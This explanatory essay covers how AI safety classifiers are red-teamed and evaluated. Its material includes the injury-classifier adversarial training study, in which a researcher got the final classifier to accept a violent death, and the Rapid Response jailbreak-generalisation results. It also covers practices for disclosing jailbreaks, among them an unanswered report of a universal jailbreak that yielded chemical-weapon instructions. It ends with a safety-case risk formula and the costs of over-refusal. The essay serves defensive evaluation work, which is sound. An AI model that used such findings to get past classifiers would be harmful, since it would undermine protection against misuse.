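Training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed. In a larger comparison, researchers randomly assigned contractors a classifier each day without telling them which one it was, and again found that training doubled the time. The test detected no change in ordinary performance. But with only two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could have overlooked a substantial change.

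The team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. It had hoped for a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never missed an injury, but it fell well short. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies.

The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks instead of getting better at recognising injuries. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a passing hint at an earlier killing. The researchers had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks made with the tool. They thought they should have rewarded the most blatant failures and retrained much more often, which would have forced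 contractors to find new tactics.

All these models are far weaker than current ones, but the study is a useful warning that a classifier can become harder for one group to attack while keeping serious weaknesses.

### Holding back attackers as well as prompts

A retrained classifier's good score on the attacks it learned from is weak evidence that it will catch new ones. Keeping a random fifth of the attacks out of training and testing on those doesn't solve the problem, because the same people wrote them using the same tricks.

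In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of test attacks matters. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model generate many similar prompts, and trained an input classifier on them. The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new prompts of the same kinds, but only a little more than 15-fold on modified versions of those jailbreaks. From a starting rate of 48%, for example, a 240-fold fall would leave 0.2% and a 15-fold fall would leave 3.2%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

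The systems in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact reductions are out of date. Even its harder test used attacks related to ones the classifier had seen, and a completely new kind of jailbreak might succeed more often.

An evaluator should therefore withhold some attackers' work from the developer, as well as some prompts. With ten testers, the developer might train on the attacks of seven and never see those of the other three. Those three should then write new attacks against the retrained classifier, because their old ones were not adapted to it. The same applies to programs that generate attacks. Once the developer has trained on attacks from all ten testers, the evaluator needs at least one new tester for the next round.

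### Testing again after each change

Retraining can also raise the false positive rate or make the classifier miss attacks it had learned to catch. After each change to the classifier, its threshold or the model it protects, the operator should repeat the measurement on ordinary data and rerun the static test set. A new round of adaptive testing is worth its cost after a larger change, such as a new design, and at regular intervals between such changes.

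The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI predicts a new model's ordinary behaviour before launch. Researchers take real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next answer, and count the misbehaviour. They tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed significantly between versions, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fall 92% of the time. Standard tests, many of which use handwritten or deliberately tricky questions, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

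An operator could replay old conversations through a new classifier in the same way. This would show how the change would affect existing users, but not how attackers would respond to it.

### Reporting a jailbreak in confidence

Publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before releasing a public version without operational details. Governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the unredacted version.

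Researchers without such contacts may have no way to report what they find. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

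The existing ways to report jailbreaks also have faults. To report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Neither company's terms make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The developer, which would be embarrassed by a serious finding, also grades the severity of each report, often using a rubric that the researcher can't see. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is agreed, but the programme pays nothing.

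Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he and Barton-Cooper have direct experience and a stake in the outcome. They want agreements that expire after a fix or a set period, public rubrics, and eventually an independent body that receives reports and notifies every affected company. Software security has had such a body since 1988. A time limit is riskier for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws because a modified jailbreak may still work after the fix, as Peng and colleagues' results suggest. The two writers partly allow for this by proposing that researchers publish only a high-level account.

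An evaluator working under contract should settle the terms before testing begins, including who may see the results and who decides how severe a finding is if the two sides disagree.

### From attacker effort to an estimate of risk

Suppose testers needed 60 days to get a model to answer a set of dangerous questions. To decide whether to launch, the developer has to judge whether 60 days is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how a developer could turn such a result into an estimate of harm. A developer needs this kind of argument only if the model would be dangerous without safeguards. If the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the developer can instead make what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case.

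In the example, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer records how many requests each tester has got answered over time. When it would have banned a tester's account, it instead tells the tester and adds a time penalty, because a real ban would interrupt the search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

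The developer then estimates the yearly harm from novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. Safeguards lower $p(t)$ by making each stage take longer. If a novice sends $Q$ requests a day and needs an extra $E(r)$ days to get $r$ requests past the safeguards, then

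$$p_{\text{with}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{without}}(r/Q).$$

In an invented example, a project needs 300 answers from an AI system, at 10 a day. It takes 30 days without safeguards and 90 days with them, because the red team needed 60 days to get past them. Ten people a year try. Five would persist for 30 days, and one of those five for 90. Anyone who gets all the answers has a 20% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, and the others have no chance of causing any. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year without safeguards and 200 with them. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system, here zero, and compares the result with a limit it set in advance.

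The red team supplies only one of the inputs to the estimate. If three people rather than one would persist for 90 days, the estimate rises from 200 deaths to 600, even though the test results haven't changed. The table shows what supports each main step in the argument.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only through the route studied | Experts' judgment of capability tests |
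| The harmful requests are representative | Experts' judgment |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements |
| Time lost to account bans | A separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal methods |
| Testers are more capable than novices | Hiring standards and large payments |
| Number of attempts, persistence and damage | Experts' estimates |
| The company will respond in time | Its own policy |

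Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple and its inputs are highly uncertain. Some of its assumptions are false, such as that novices will ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards, but Clymer and colleagues say developers can choose cautious versions of them. The method still makes the judgments explicit, so a critic can dispute the number of persistent attackers instead of arguing about whether a filter is "robust".

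The estimate can change quickly after launch if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In a simulation of this by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass the limit because a dangerous project takes time. The developer in their example keeps testing after launch and promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a warning. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and it would be too long for a harm that needs only a few answers or a few days. They say the argument is difficult to make for such harms.

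### When strict standards block ordinary users

A common objection to designing for the worst case is that it inconveniences ordinary users every day. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful. If a stricter threshold raises the share of harmful exchanges caught from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.15%, the service stops one more harmful exchange a day and refuses 10,000 more harmless ones.

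Even that comparison may overstate the benefit of the stricter threshold, because a determined attacker will try again. If tries are independent, the attacker needs an average of five to get through at the old threshold and ten at the new one, so the 10,000 refusals add an average of five tries. The benefit is greater if the operator bans an account after three flags, because the stricter threshold then lowers the attacker's chance of getting through on one account from 49% to 27%.

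The right standard depends on how much harm a single miss does. In a talk on their 2022 study, Ziegler and colleagues distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where avoiding the worst failures matters most. In a high-stakes setting, it may be reasonable to accept 10,000 refusals in exchange for a modest delay.

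False positives also do more harm in some settings than in others. Ziegler and colleagues' classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless story continuations, yet readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones, because the system could write another continuation. A chat assistant that refused a quarter of its users' questions would be of little use. An operator can therefore set a strict threshold for the few subjects where one answer could be catastrophic and a looser one everywhere else, and offer a safer alternative when something is blocked.
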